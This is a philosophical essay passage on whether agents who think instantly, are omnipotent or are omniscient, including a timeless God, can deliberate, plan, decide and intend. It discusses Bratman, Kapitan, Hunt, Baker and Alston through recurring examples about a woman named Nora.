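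Aquinas also denied that God arrives at means the way people do. In an article of the *Summa Theologiae* on whether God's will has a cause, he compares willing with understanding. A student may grasp the premises of a proof and then work out the conclusion, so that knowing the premises causes her to know the conclusion. Someone who takes in the whole proof at a glance does not move from one to the other, but still sees that the conclusion depends on the premises. Nora wills the way the student reasons, since wanting to be dry makes her want the umbrella. According to Aquinas, God wills everything in a single act, so willing the end does not cause God to will the means. But God can still will that one thing be for the sake of another. For example, he says God willed that people have hands to serve their intellects.

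A novelist does something similar when she has a detective take a lamp into a cellar to see a body. The novelist does not need the lamp, because she could have given the cellar a window, but she still intends the lamp to be for seeing by.

The comparison helps answer Mill's charge of weakness, because the novelist isn't using the lamp to overcome a difficulty she faces. But it doesn't explain why she put a lamp in the story, and Aquinas has to go back to the value of an orderly world for that. If he is right, God doesn't move from wanting an end to wanting the means, which is a large part of human practical thinking. God still has purposes, though, because the hands are still for something.

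### Planning and slow thinking

People also decide what to do in advance, sometimes years in advance, and the usual explanation is another limitation. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why we form intentions for the future instead of deciding when the time comes. He answers that thinking takes time, and we may have little of it when we have to act. We also need to coordinate what we do now with what we will do later, and with what other people are doing.

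Richard Holton gives a similar explanation in a passage that Tenenbaum quotes in *Minimalism about Intention*. Information is scarce and reasoning takes effort, so people need to store a decision in a form that lets them act on it later without reasoning it through again.

Suppose that Nora decides in January to build a house for her parents, who are moving to her town in December. To find out how much of her planning depends on slow thinking, we can turn her into one of the frictionless deliberators that Bratman (1987) named in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, with full information but still with ordinary hands and an ordinary bank account. (Her information had better not include what she is about to decide, since that raises problems of its own.)

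The ordinary Nora decides on brick in January so that she won't have to think about it in May with a bricklayer waiting. The frictionless Nora can leave the question until someone has to act on it. If bricks take two months to arrive, she has to order them in March, but she can see that in March without having settled it in January.

Even if brick and stone are exactly equal, Nora has no need to pick one before March. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive. More thinking can't break an exact tie, so the need to pick doesn't come from slow thinking. But Nora can order either without settling on one beforehand. If she orders brick, it will be the better choice once the bricks are on their way.

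Intentions also reduce the number of options that people have to consider. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening and to meet an old friend that afternoon. When he thinks about how to reach the airport, he can ignore the afternoon limousine, because taking it would mean missing his friend, and he only has to compare a taxi with a bus. A frictionless deliberator would gain nothing from this shorter list, because it could compare every combination of flights, friends and vehicles. It could rule out impossible combinations, such as taking the limousine and meeting the friend, without relying on an earlier intention.

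The same thing happens to the stability of intentions, which Bratman treats as one of their defining features. In his example, someone has chosen a play over a piano concert and finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might prefer the concert if he thought it over again, but that would take time and might upset his other plans, so it can be reasonable for him to buy the ticket without reconsidering. If thinking took no time and upset no plans, he could reconsider at every moment without losing anything. The frictionless Nora therefore has no use for the resistance to reconsideration that, for Bratman, helps to make something an intention. In January she prefers to build a house and predicts that she will build one, but by his standard she may not intend to.

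All this assumes her preferences stay the same. If she knew she would want to spend the money on a boat whenever she passed the harbour, she might find resolutions useful however fast she could think.

The need to coordinate with other people is a stronger reason for a fast thinker to plan. Suppose that Nora and an equally quick-witted friend want to meet at a park with two gates, and neither gate is better than the other. Each should go wherever the other is going, so neither can work out where to go just by thinking about the gates. One of them has to choose, and if Nora says "the north gate", they both have a reason to go there. It is debatable whether she has formed an intention in Bratman's sense, since she will go because her friend will be there and doesn't need to resist second thoughts. But she has settled in advance where they will meet, which is one of the things intentions are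 for, and no increase in her speed of thought would have made that unnecessary.

Bratman later added a reason for planning that does not depend on slow thinking, which is that we care about governing our own lives over time, and planning is part of how we do it. Millgram's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of the same name, explains why Bratman needed this reason. Limited time for thinking supports a general policy of sticking to plans, but when reconsidering would clearly help on a particular occasion, a person who refuses seems merely stubborn.

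Millgram doubts that most people care about this as much as the argument needs, since they readily have children or take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. The argument applies to the frictionless Nora only if governing her life requires more than doing, at each moment, what she then sees most reason to do, and it is not obvious that it does. In any case, Millgram reports that Bratman allows for agents who are not planning agents.

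### Building without planning ahead

Nora still has to lay the bricks one at a time, however fast she thinks. Ferrero argues in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that frictionless deliberators who are not omnipotent will have to take on activities that unfold over time, and do the right parts in the right order. He calls such an activity temporally unified if the agent takes each step because she sees and approves of the whole activity, and expects to take the later steps for the same reason.

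When Nora digs a trench for the foundations, she is digging it as part of building a house. The trench is useless without walls, so digging it makes sense only if she will go on to build them. Ferrero argues that someone who intends an activity of this kind rationally ought to believe that, as long as she remains able to continue, she will go on approving of it until it is finished. If Nora is sure that she will lose interest by April, she should either stop digging or give up that belief.

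The rule does not require her to have decided anything beforehand, or even to remember what she intended yesterday. If she forgot every night that she had meant to build a house, she could look at the half-built walls each morning, see at once that finishing them was best, and continue building.

Ferrero calls the intentions that guide such activities future-directed, in the unusual sense that the activities finish in the future. Nora's is an intention in action, and it extends into the future only because houses take a long time to build.

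Bratman holds that it is irrational to drop an intention while still confidently regarding one's grounds for it as adequate, even if the grounds for something else are equally good. Ferrero disagrees, and sees no irrationality in a single switch between equally well-supported options. If nothing Nora has done favours brick over stone, she may change from one to the other. Switching constantly would waste time and effort, but that is an objection to the habit rather than to any particular change of mind.

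Tenenbaum goes further and argues that only intentions in action create rational requirements of their own. In an example from Anscombe, one person says he is replenishing a house's water supply, and another sets out to make a hole in the pipe with a pickaxe. Tenenbaum thinks the clearest case of practical incoherence would be one person doing both, mending the pipe with one hand and making holes in it with the other.

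Tenenbaum tests the idea with the example of a holiday. A man judges that it would be good to go away in December, finds several destinations equally attractive and settles on Paris. A few days later he is paid and buys a ticket that he can't return. Before he settles on Paris, his judgement that he should have a holiday explains anything that rationality requires of him. After he buys the ticket, he has new reasons to go to Paris. So his decision could make a difference of its own only in the days between, and Tenenbaum argues that changing to another equally good city then would not in itself be irrational. He thinks a rule against constantly reconsidering is more plausible, but its best support comes from human limitations, and he has doubts about that too.

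If Tenenbaum is right, future-directed intentions never placed any special demands on Nora, and she can lose them without becoming less rational. If Bratman is right, she has lost something that slower people need. On both views, she is digging the trench so that her parents will have somewhere to live.

### Power without work

Now suppose that Nora also becomes all-powerful. She wills that there should be a house, and there is one. She no longer needs to dig or lay bricks, and the long activity that Ferrero described has disappeared. (If she had gained the power and kept her slow mind, she would have had good reason to think before each wish, as King Midas found when his dinner turned to gold.)

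With unlimited power, Nora may not need even the house. McTaggart would ask why she made one if she could keep her parents warm and dry in an open field. If warmth and dryness were all she wanted, she would have no need for it. But perhaps she wanted them to have a home, with a garden and a kitchen where their friends could sit. Then the house is part of what she wanted, and she could not have had that home without it. Unlimited power removes her need for things she valued only as means, unless some end logically depends on them.

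Anscombe thought practical reasoning needed some distance between an action and its result, and the all-powerful Nora has almost none. But if we ask her why she made the house, she can still answer that it would be good for her parents to live there. Her series of reasons is much shorter than a builder's, but it still ends with something desirable.

Mill's remark about arms suggests that the all-powerful Nora can act intentionally, even though her action takes no effort. Kapitan thinks that intending an action involves a sense that it will take effort, so it might seem that she isn't really doing anything. But people normally move their arms intentionally without using any means, and often without noticing any effort. A man who stretches because it feels good has an aim in stretching, and Nora can affect the rest of the world as directly as he moves his arms.

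An all-powerful agent's intentions would be simpler than ours in one respect. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He hits the first through skill, and seems to do so intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard. But it would be irrational to intend both when he knew he couldn't hit both, and it isn't irrational to try both games. Bratman concludes that he hit the first target intentionally without having intended to hit it. It made sense to try for both because he was likely to miss. An agent who could not fail would have no reason to aim at two incompatible things in the hope of getting one, so she would never do something intentionally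 without intending it in this way.

A plan helps an agent get from now to some later action, so an agent who can think and act without delay has little use for one. But even an instantaneous action can have a purpose. Nora's parents are not moving until December. In March, the all-powerful Nora has done nothing about the house and doesn't need to commit herself to anything. If someone asked about her plans, she could only predict what she would do. But when she makes the house in December, she could say it was for her parents to live in, just as she could if she had spent nine months laying bricks.

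## Can a mind that already knows what it will do decide or intend to do it?

The fast-thinking Nora who built a house for her parents knew everything except what she was about to decide. Suppose she knows that too, so that on Sunday evening she is certain she will take the umbrella out of the cupboard at ten past eight on Monday. She can hardly go on comparing the umbrella with the raincoat. It is also unclear whether she can decide on the umbrella, or even intend to take it.

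An all-knowing God would already know everything he will ever do. Whether he could still decide or intend to do it matters to believers, as Kapitan (1991) points out in *Agency and Omniscience*. They trust God to carry out his plans, and there would be little point in trusting a being that could not both know and act.

### From a governor to God

In 1964 Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate while already knowing the outcome. Pendergraft retells two of his examples in *Against deliberation restrictions*. A governor who announces that his forthcoming deliberations will lead him to reprieve a prisoner seems to have nothing left to deliberate about. A bridegroom who sees preparations for his wedding all around him can't take them as reliable signs that he is about to be married while still deliberating about whether to marry.

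Taylor used this against determinism. As Lee explains in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, the reasoning is that we do deliberate, but we couldn't if it were possible to know beforehand what we would do. Determinism would make that possible, so determinism is false. The claim that the mere possibility of such knowledge rules out deliberation seems much too strong. The bridegroom has trouble deliberating because he knows what he will do. He would have no trouble if he didn't know and some physicist could have worked it out. But God does know, so Taylor's examples threaten the idea that God deliberates more than they threaten determinism.

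La Croix (1976), in *Omniprescience and Divine Determinism*, drew out consequences for God that he thought other people had missed. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, boils his central argument down to this:

1. If God decides at some time to do something, there is an earlier time at which God does not know whether he will decide to do it.
2. At every time, God knows everything that will happen later.
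3. So God never decides to do anything.

La Croix assumed that facts about the future can be known and that God's decisions happen in time, and a theist could deny either assumption. He also concluded that God has no free will and acts only from necessity. Kapitan defended the argument about decisions but thought it did not show that God acts from necessity, because a God who never decided anything might still have been able to act differently.

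### What can a theist give up?

Hunt arranges the possible claims about foreknowledge in order of severity. If someone already knows that a thing is going to happen, then that person cannot

1. deliberate about it,
2. make a decision about it,
3. intentionally do it or refrain from it, or
4. do it or refrain from it at all.

An agent loses little by not deliberating. Descartes thought an agent who always recognised clearly what was true and good would not need to deliberate. Reichenbach (1984), in *Omniscience and deliberation*, argued that even if foreknowledge stops God from deliberating, it does not follow that God cannot act intentionally.

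David Basinger objected that most believers would not accept a God who never deliberates. A father hands his son a glass of water when asked, without deliberating, but Basinger thought believers imagine God responding to prayer after seriously comparing alternatives. Pendergraft replies that people compare alternatives because they are unsure which is best, and God is not unsure. This seems right. A person who prays presumably wants God to take the request into account, but it is hard to see why they would want God to be unsure how to respond.

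It is harder for a theist to accept that God makes no decisions, but a theist might manage it, because someone can act intentionally without deciding. When the umbrella was the only thing left in the house, Nora took it to stay dry without deciding between it and anything else. But if God cannot do anything intentionally, then he did not mean to create the world, and few theists could accept that. The only claim left after this is the fourth, which Hunt calls simply false. A woman with hay fever who knows that she will sneeze in the barn still sneezes. So the argument is mostly about intentional action.

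### Smith and the concert

Philip Quinn answered La Croix in 1978 with an example of someone who seems to know his own decision in advance. Smith knows that if White invites him tomorrow morning to a concert that evening, he will decide to go, and will go. Smith then learns that White is going to invite him, and infers that tomorrow he will decide to go.

Kapitan thinks Smith has misdescribed himself. We usually know what we will do if something happens because we already intend to do it if it happens. Smith already intended to go if White invited him, and when he heard about the invitation, he drew the conclusion and made up his mind immediately. Tomorrow he will only rehearse a decision he made today. Kapitan gives the example of deciding one night to go swimming at nine the next morning. When he woke up, he thought of the swim again and still intended to go, but he did not make up his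 mind a second time.

That handles the Smith example, but it works less well for one that Kapitan takes from Stocker. A man who hates winter sports is engaged to a woman who loves skiing. He knows that his tastes will grow more like hers, so he knows that next winter he will decide to go skiing. Kapitan wonders whether the man really knows this, and whether he is so eager to please her that he already intends to ski. Either could be true, but the example requires neither. Kapitan himself admits doubts about whether it is a law that nobody knows their own decisions in advance.

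He therefore bases his argument on what people assume when they decide. To decide is to select one option from several that one takes to be open. Sally goes into an ice-cream shop believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes it, it gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she does not regard chocolate as open. Kapitan concludes that anyone who regards an option as open believes that nothing has yet settled the matter and that she has not yet decided it. Unlike a human being, an all-knowing God could not be wrong about this, so if God regarded an option as open, there would have to be something that God did not yet know.

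Quinn had also suggested that time might have had a first moment and that God made all his decisions then, so there would have been no earlier time when God did not know what he would decide. Kapitan answers that even at the first moment God would have had to regard his options as open. So at the moment he was deciding, God would have correctly believed that he had not yet decided.

This argument proves too much, because by the same reasoning the ordinary Nora believes, at the instant she settles on the umbrella, that she hasn't settled on it. It is more natural to say that her sense of openness comes before the decision and ends with it. Kapitan could then insist that a decision requires an earlier time when the matter was open. But Quinn can then drop the word "decision", as he did later in the same paper when he suggested that God might have intentions fixed from eternity without ever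 deciding on them.

### Kapitan's argument against divine intentions

Kapitan replied that intending is no easier for God than deciding. We do not intend to breathe or blink, because these things happen anyway, and he asks why anyone would bother to intend something that they thought was going to happen regardless. In 1991 he made this into a full argument, which Hunt restates roughly as follows:

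1. There is nothing that God does not know.
2. God is an agent.
3. An agent must at some time acquire an intention to do something.
4. One acquires an intention to do something only if one regards doing it as open.
5. One regards doing it as open only if one does not know whether one will do it.

The last four premises imply that there is something God does not know, which contradicts the first. Kapitan expects the theist to give up either God's knowledge or God's agency.

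To regard something as open, in his sense, is to believe that intending it might bring it about, that it won't happen unless one intends it, and that whether one will intend it is not yet settled. Hunt illustrates the first two beliefs with an umbrella. He would not form an intention to take it if he thought that someone had welded it to its stand, or if he had a servant who always followed him with it when it rained.

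Kapitan uses the example of Nathan to discuss the belief that the matter is not yet settled. Nathan could drink whiskey if he tried but has ruled it out on moral grounds. Hunt compares him with a man who has a crippling phobia of umbrellas because his step-parents used them to punish him. The man with the phobia believes he *can't* pick one up, whereas Nathan believes only that he *won't* drink, and he could reopen the question whenever he liked. Knowing what one will do seems more like Nathan's situation than like a phobia, which already gives some reason to doubt the argument.

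### Hunt's replies

Kapitan thought that agents must acquire their intentions. His reason was that only acquisition could distinguish an intention from an innate propensity, which we have without ever acquiring it.

Hunt thinks plenty of other things distinguish intentions from other propensities. Suppose he takes an umbrella when he goes out to buy his wife a present. He does so intentionally because his action depends on his belief that it is raining, his wish to stay dry, his knowledge of how umbrellas work and his plan for the afternoon. If he takes it because of a hypnotist's suggestion, or because the handle catches in his pocket, his behaviour is not intentional because it does not depend on these things in that way. He would also have acquired the hypnotist's suggestion at a particular time, so acquiring a propensity is not enough to make it an intention.

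He adds that if Kapitan were right, the theist would have little to worry about. Suppose a believer learns that God has no intentions, only propensities that are just like intentions except that God never came to have them. She could reasonably answer that this is enough, because she trusted God to keep his promises and doesn't care whether he adopted that policy at a particular time.

We can test this on a human being. Suppose that at ten past eight on Monday a machine makes an exact copy of Nora, including her beliefs, her wants and her intention to take the umbrella. The copy opens the cupboard. If we ask her why, she correctly says that she is getting the umbrella to stay dry. She never decided to take it, although she seems to remember deciding, and she has intended to take it for as long as she has existed. Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to what she is doing, and so does Davidson's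 account, because a belief and a pro-attitude are causing her to act. It would be strange to deny that she has the intention just because she never went through the process of forming it.

Hunt also denies that openness requires ignorance. Suppose he has decided to fail a student but has not yet entered the mark. He believes that he will fail the student, that he will do so only if he decides to, and that he is still free to change his mind. These beliefs are consistent because the first is about what will happen, the second is about what that depends on, and the third is about what could happen.

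Kapitan wrote that if a thing is going to occur, there is no need for effort, and if it is not, effort has no chance of succeeding. He later denied that he had meant to argue this way. Hunt compares this to an argument from the bombing of London in 1940 that precautions are either ineffective or superfluous, because either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. But people who survive may survive *because* they went to the shelter. Similarly, it can be certain that Nora will arrive dry and also true that she will arrive dry only because she intends to take an umbrella.

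But the teacher has already decided, and Kapitan could say that the teacher knows what he will do because he has decided. A better case for Hunt would be someone who knows what he will intend but does not intend it yet. Alvin Goldman tells a story about a man who finds a book of predictions about his own life. Every prediction so far has come true, so he trusts the book completely. It ends by predicting that he will kill himself in five years. He believes this too, but his life is going well and he does not intend to kill himself. He will come to intend it only if his circumstances become much worse.

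Kapitan might still say that by then the man could not form the intention, because he would remember the book. But the prediction gives him no reason to do what it predicts. If he had also read in the book that he would order soup on a certain Friday, he would still need a reason to order it that day, such as feeling cold. It seems he could order it for that reason while already knowing that he would.

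Kapitan gave a more technical defence in 1990 and 1991. He held that an action is open to someone only if nothing they believe implies that they will do it or that they won't. An all-knowing being believes everything true, so no action is open to it. Hunt asks why *all* of an agent's beliefs should count. The belief that Nora will take the umbrella implies that she will take it, but every statement implies itself. Beliefs about the past are better candidates, because nothing can be done about the past. Nora might well think that she has no choice if facts about the past guarantee that she will take the umbrella, but she need not think so if only a fact about Monday guarantees it.

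### Kapitan's answer

Kapitan replied in 1994 that an agent who knew the future would see each outcome as either guaranteed or ruled out. He also gave new arguments for his premises, and Hunt (1996) addresses each of them in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*.

One argument is that intending settles the mind, and a mind cannot be settled unless it was unsettled before. Hunt replies that this describes deciding rather than intending. He intends to phone his mother this evening, but he settled his mind on it two hours ago and is not doing so now.

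Kapitan also argues that general intentions are not enough for action. An innate intention to help the needy would not lead someone to help *that* man over there *now*. They would have to acquire a more specific intention, which requires information about the man. Kapitan thinks this information comes only from some sort of contact with him. Hunt says that "acquire" can mean either to start having something or to have it because of something else. Gold acquires its malleability from its atomic structure, although it has always been malleable. God's knowledge of the man could likewise depend on the man even if God has always had it.

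Kapitan's best argument uses Hunt's own point about the past against him. If God has always known what he will do, that knowledge is a fact about the past, and it guarantees that he will do it. Hunt accepts this as an improvement but says it needs a small repair. Some statements that seem to be about the past are partly about the future. "I drank schnapps on 1 May 1994 for the last time" is false if the speaker drinks schnapps again tomorrow. "God *knew* on Sunday that he would act on Monday" is also partly about the future, because a belief counts as knowledge only if it turns out true. Kapitan should have said that God *believed* it. That looks like a fact about Sunday alone, and because God cannot be mistaken, it also guarantees that he will act.

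The repaired argument belongs to a much older dispute over whether God's past beliefs leave human beings free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* illustrates the relevant kind of fixity with spilled milk, which nobody can now do anything about. Followers of William of Ockham say that God's belief on Sunday isn't fixed in the same way as milk spilled that day, because they treat the belief as partly a fact about the future.

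Hunt does not try to settle this, but he is surely right that Kapitan's case has changed. It began as an argument about the psychology of anyone who knows what they will do, but it now depends on a disputed claim about the past. If that claim is true, it threatens the freedom of everyone whose actions God foresees.

### When the reasons run out

An agent who always saw clearly what was good, like the one Descartes described, would not need to deliberate. But this is true only if one option is better than the others. *Agency Incompatibilism and Divine Agency* gives an example in which the best thing for God to do is to part the Red Sea. He could part it at one spot or one centimetre further west, and it is hard to believe that anything of value depends on which he chooses.

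E. J. Coffman's *Omniprescience and serious deliberation* examines an argument about such choices. In his terms, someone deliberates seriously when they try to choose between incompatible courses of action, knowing that their reasons do not conclusively favour any of them. The argument is that an agent could not deliberate seriously if it were always consciously and completely certain of every truth about the future. Coffman thinks this is the most promising argument of its kind and that it should disturb many traditional theists. But he thinks it fails, because it depends on the claim that such knowledge is incompatible with freedom. If he is right, the result is much the same as for Kapitan's argument.

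Coffman's 2011 paper has "tough choices" in its title, which suggests something weightier than a centimetre of seabed. Nora might have to choose between nursing her father and taking a job she has wanted for years. People deliberate for a long time about such choices, and they spend much of that time looking for a consideration they have missed. An all-knowing mind has not missed any. Once it sees that its reasons do not decide the matter, it can only pick, so a God who could not deliberate seriously might not be giving up much.

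Ties do make it harder to say how God knows what he will do. Suppose he has equally strong reasons to part the sea in either of two places. He can't work out from those reasons which place he will choose, and foreseeing the sea parted in one place gives him no reason to part it there. The most natural answer is that he knows because he has picked one of them.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

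The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Programs that reason about their own output run into a formal version of this problem. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker uses the idea in an argument that has nothing to do with God, but he first corrects it, because deliberation often makes prediction possible. When the ordinary Nora decides to take the umbrella, she can predict that she will take it.

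Baker therefore distinguishes two ways of knowing what one will do. Nora's knowledge is *deliberative* when it comes from her own conclusion about what to do, and *non-deliberative* when it comes from anything else, such as a brain scan, an oracle or long experience of her own habits. Baker's revised slogan is that non-deliberative prediction crowds out deliberation. If Nora had already worked out from the state of her brain that she would take the umbrella, it would be pointless for her to ask herself whether to take it.

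Pendergraft thinks that even the revised slogan is false. In an example from Hunt, Gavin is the last of many plaintiffs to receive a settlement offer. All the others have accepted, but they aren't allowed to tell him the terms. Gavin has no reason to think he is different, so he concludes that he will accept too. Then he goes into the room, hears the terms and weighs them. In another version, his wife, who knows him better than he knows himself, tells him that he will accept. Pendergraft thinks Gavin has settled the question of what he will do but still has to decide whether to accept.

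It is a good example, but Gavin could be wrong. The terms might be insulting, and weighing them is how he would find out. Baker allows for such cases. Someone who knows from experience that they never finish a paper without a deadline can still think about whether to finish this one, since this might be the time they show some backbone. So he restricts his claim to people who are certain. Pendergraft answers that greater confidence should make no difference, because what stops us from deliberating is a lack of control. Baker then needs to show that certainty takes away control, and he has an argument for this. Applied to an all-knowing and perfectly rational Nora, it goes like this:

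1. Nora is going to take the umbrella intentionally, so she is going to decide to take it. Since she knows everything, she believes that she will take it, and that she will take it only if she decides to.
2. She is certain of these beliefs, and they rest on evidence other than her own deliberation. No further evidence could rationally change them, and nobody can drop a belief at will.
3. A rational person cannot decide to leave the umbrella behind while still believing that she will take it.
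4. So Nora cannot decide to leave it behind.
5. If she cannot decide to leave it behind, she could do so only by luck, and what happens by luck is not in her power.
6. So taking the umbrella is inevitable for her.

Hunt had accused Kapitan of making every rational agent reason like a fatalist. Baker replies that an all-knowing rational agent would have to reason like one, even if fatalism is false for the rest of us.

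The claim that Nora's belief is outside her control is doubtful. She believes she will take the umbrella partly because she is going to decide to, and she would have believed otherwise if she had been going to decide otherwise. Baker accepts this but says it is too late once she knows. An Ockhamist would disagree for the same reason as before, so Baker has not entirely avoided the dispute about fatalism.

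The opening step also assumes that Nora is going to *decide* to take the umbrella, because she is going to take it intentionally. So even if the rest of the argument is right, she still acts intentionally, though she has no alternatives and no rational point in deliberating.

### Ideal advisers

Baker argues against a family of theories about what people have reason to do. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that you have most reason to do whatever you would do, or advise yourself to do, if you were perfectly rational and knew everything. On this view, Nora ought to take the umbrella because an ideal version of her would want her to. If such a version of Nora is impossible, it cannot be what makes this true.

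A defender of Smith could suggest that the ideal Nora sets aside her knowledge of what she will do, as a teacher marking essays ignores what she knows about her students' taste in music. But the teacher ignores it because it is irrelevant, and on Smith's theory nothing is relevant or irrelevant until the ideal agent has chosen. Baker compares this to an archer aiming into the wind, which makes sense if the target already has a bull's-eye, but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever a straight shot would land. He concedes that there might be independent reasons to set the knowledge aside in a less ambitious theory, such as one about morality alone.

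He also concedes that an ideal agent could decide everything first and become all-knowing afterwards. This is consistent, but she would be a poor adviser, because she would have decided in ignorance and could no longer change her mind.

A more promising reply is that the ideal Nora does not need to deliberate because her desires are already in order. Baker allows that some theories of this kind might survive, such as one on which desires are rational if they fit together and would persist under full information. Smith cannot easily adopt this approach, since he wants his theory to explain why it is rational to want what one believes one has reason to want, and his explanation depends on deliberation. Theists are not committed to such a theory and usually already deny that God deliberates, so Baker's argument is a bigger problem for Smith's ideal agent than for God.

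Baker thinks Smith may do best to settle for an adviser who is nearly perfect. But an adviser could fall short of perfection in several ways. One might not know her own future acts, another might be unable to correct her desires by reflection, and another might deliberate despite what she knows. These advisers could give different advice, and Baker sees no principled way to choose between them.

### Knowing by deciding

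Hunt's principle about intentional action applies to people who know what they will do *before* they intend to do it, not to people who know it because they intend to do it. Most of us know our own plans in the second way, and Kapitan relied on this in his answer to Quinn. Once he had decided at night to go swimming, he already knew what he would intend and do in the morning. A theist can say much the same about God, except that God did not decide at any particular time. God has always intended to make the world, and because of that intention he has always known that he would make it.

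A critic can rule this out only by defending the premise that every intention has a beginning, and the arguments for that premise are weak. The theist has to defend the claim that God's knowledge of his own acts comes from his intentions, rather than the reverse. If God learned what he was going to do by looking ahead, he would, like the man with the book, still need a reason to do any of it.

Baker would object that an all-knowing agent always has evidence of what it will do besides its own decision. Nora may have decided by herself to take the umbrella, but she can also predict from the laws of nature and the state of her brain that she will take it. This prediction would make further deliberation pointless, but it would not obviously undermine an intention she already has. If an oracle confirms on Sunday night that Nora will take the umbrella as planned, she still intends to take it, and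 her purpose is still to stay dry.

Besides, Nora's evidence came from the state of her brain before she decided and from the laws that govern it, which she did not choose. Most theists deny that anything earlier causes God to act, so he would have no evidence of this sort. He could foresee the effects of his acts, but those depend on his acts, which depend on his intentions.

A God like this never goes from being undecided to being decided. The father with the glass of water forms his intention when his son asks. A God who has always known that the boy would ask cannot form his intention then, but he can always have intended to give the boy the water if the boy asked, much as Smith intended to go to the concert if White invited him. The boy would still get the water because he had asked for it.

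## Can a mind outside time, or without parts, intend anything?

The God who has always intended to give the boy his water exists in time, since "always" would mean nothing otherwise. Many theologians hold that God is timeless, and many of them also hold that he is simple, meaning that he has no parts or distinct properties. Both doctrines make it harder to see how he could intend anything. A timeless God could not form a plan at one moment and carry it out at a later one. If God is also simple, his intention could not be distinct from anything else in him.

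### Does intending take time?

In 1963 the philosopher Robert Coburn argued that nothing timeless could be a person. He thought a person must be able to do at least some of the following: remember, anticipate, reflect, deliberate, decide, intend and act intentionally. Each seemed to him to require existing in time, so a timeless being could do none of them.

Nelson Pike developed the objection in *God and Timelessness* (1970) and argued that such a being could not make anything either. Suppose a mountain appeared yesterday on the plains of Illinois, and a believer says that God made it. A timeless God did not make it yesterday, because then his action would have a date. But Pike found it absurd to say that God made it timelessly when it appeared only yesterday. A timeless God also seems unable to respond to anyone, since responses usually come after what they respond to.

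Stump and Kretzmann replied to Coburn in *Eternity*. They agreed that a timeless mind could not do many of the things on his list, since deliberating takes time, and remembering and planning ahead require a position in time. But they denied that all mental activity depends on time. A student may need an afternoon to learn a proof, but it makes no sense to ask how long it takes her to know it. They thought a timeless mind could know and will things.

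They answered Pike by separating the date of an effect from the date of the act. The mountain appeared yesterday, but God's act of willing it to appear yesterday needs no date. Alston similarly argues that God can will to choose Israel and will to become incarnate without willing one before the other, even though the results come centuries apart.

For responses, Stump and Kretzmann describe a mother who makes her son a snack at three o'clock because she expects him to ask for one at half past three. She makes it because of his request, although the request comes later. So a response has to depend on what it responds to, but doesn't have to follow it. (A critic might say that the mother is responding to her own expectation. A God to whom every moment is present would not need one.)

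According to Feser (2022), the philosopher Brian Davies gives a similar reply to people who think a free God would have to change. Davies says they wrongly picture God considering courses of action for a while and then choosing one.

These replies deal with the items on Coburn's list that are plainly processes. They are less decisive about intending, because a state can take no time and still need time to exist. A car has a speed at every instant, but its speed at noon, unlike its shape, depends on where it is just before and just after noon, so there could be no speed in a world without time. Nora's intention to get the umbrella looks more like speed than shape. If the umbrella isn't on the first shelf, she tries the second. If she gave up after the first, we might doubt that she had really intended to get it.

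### Alston's account of a timeless agent

Alston offers a detailed account of what an intention could be if, unlike a speed, it doesn't require time. He assumes, without defending it, that God is timeless, and also assumes that God is perfect and has no body. He then asks how much of the ordinary idea of action would still apply.

People close doors by moving their bodies, but God could close one directly. Alston therefore leaves bodily movement out of his account of God's actions, and the remaining question is whether God can have motives. On a theory of the mind that goes back to Franz Brentano, a mind's being directed at something is a basic fact that can't be analysed further. Thinking something good is then just a relation between a mind and a possible state of affairs, and nothing about that relation limits it to minds in time.

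Many philosophers want an analysis, though, and the most popular one when Alston was writing was functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, just as we define a loudspeaker as something that turns electronic signals into sound, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining is the state that leads people to carry an umbrella if they also mean to go out, want to stay dry and think an umbrella is the best way to do so. It also leads them to conclude that it has rained for a week if they believe it rained on the previous six days. Functionalists usually believe that human beings are purely physical, so Alston thought it would be "quite a coup" to apply functionalism to God.

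In Alston's model, a pro-attitude towards a goal combines with the knowledge that a certain act would achieve it to give the agent a tendency to do that act. It can only be a tendency, because an agent may favour things that exclude each other. God might want everyone to enjoy eternal happiness and also want hardened sinners to get a suitable punishment, which would deprive them of that happiness. Something must therefore lead from the tendencies to one particular act, and Alston calls it a volition.

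Thomas Hobbes thought that the will was simply the strongest tendency at the time. In *Functionalism and Theological Language*, Alston (1985) connected God's attitudes to God's actions by something like laws of nature. He later rejected this view because it put God under laws and made him "a mechanism" whose output depended on the interplay of its parts. That would leave God less free than human beings. In the later essay, God's tendencies influence his volition but do not determine it, so he can refrain from an act however strong his tendency to do it.

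This protects God's freedom but somewhat weakens the theory. Alston admits that the idea of an agent bringing something about has no functional definition, so functionalism cannot explain the most important step in the model.

His timeless agent lacks a good deal that humans have:

| In a human agent | In Alston's timeless God |
|---|---|
| Information from the senses | Knowledge of every truth, with the facts themselves in place of sensory input |
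| Beliefs, which may be false or hesitant | Knowledge only |
| Cravings, longings and scruples | A general favouring of some outcomes over others |
| Deliberation that ends in a decision | Volitions that depend on attitudes and knowledge, with no process in between |
| Intentions to do things later | None |
| Volitions with an aim | Volitions with an aim |

The last row matters most for purpose. Alston thinks an agent's purpose is part of what the agent wills. If he opens a door to let someone in, he wills to open it *so that* the person can come in. This may also explain why the haircut was Larry's reason for going to the barber, although he wanted a cream soda as well. Only the haircut was in his plan, so we don't have to find out which desire caused him to go.

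Alston argues that a pro-attitude can "lead to" something without coming before it. In many physical systems, one quantity depends on another at the same moment, as the height of one end of a seesaw depends on the present height of the other. Seesaws obey laws and take time to get into position, but Alston sees no reason why all dependence should require laws or time. So God can will that the Church develop the doctrine of the Trinity *because* he wants people to know the truth about him and knows that this development is necessary for that, even though neither the wanting nor the knowing came first.

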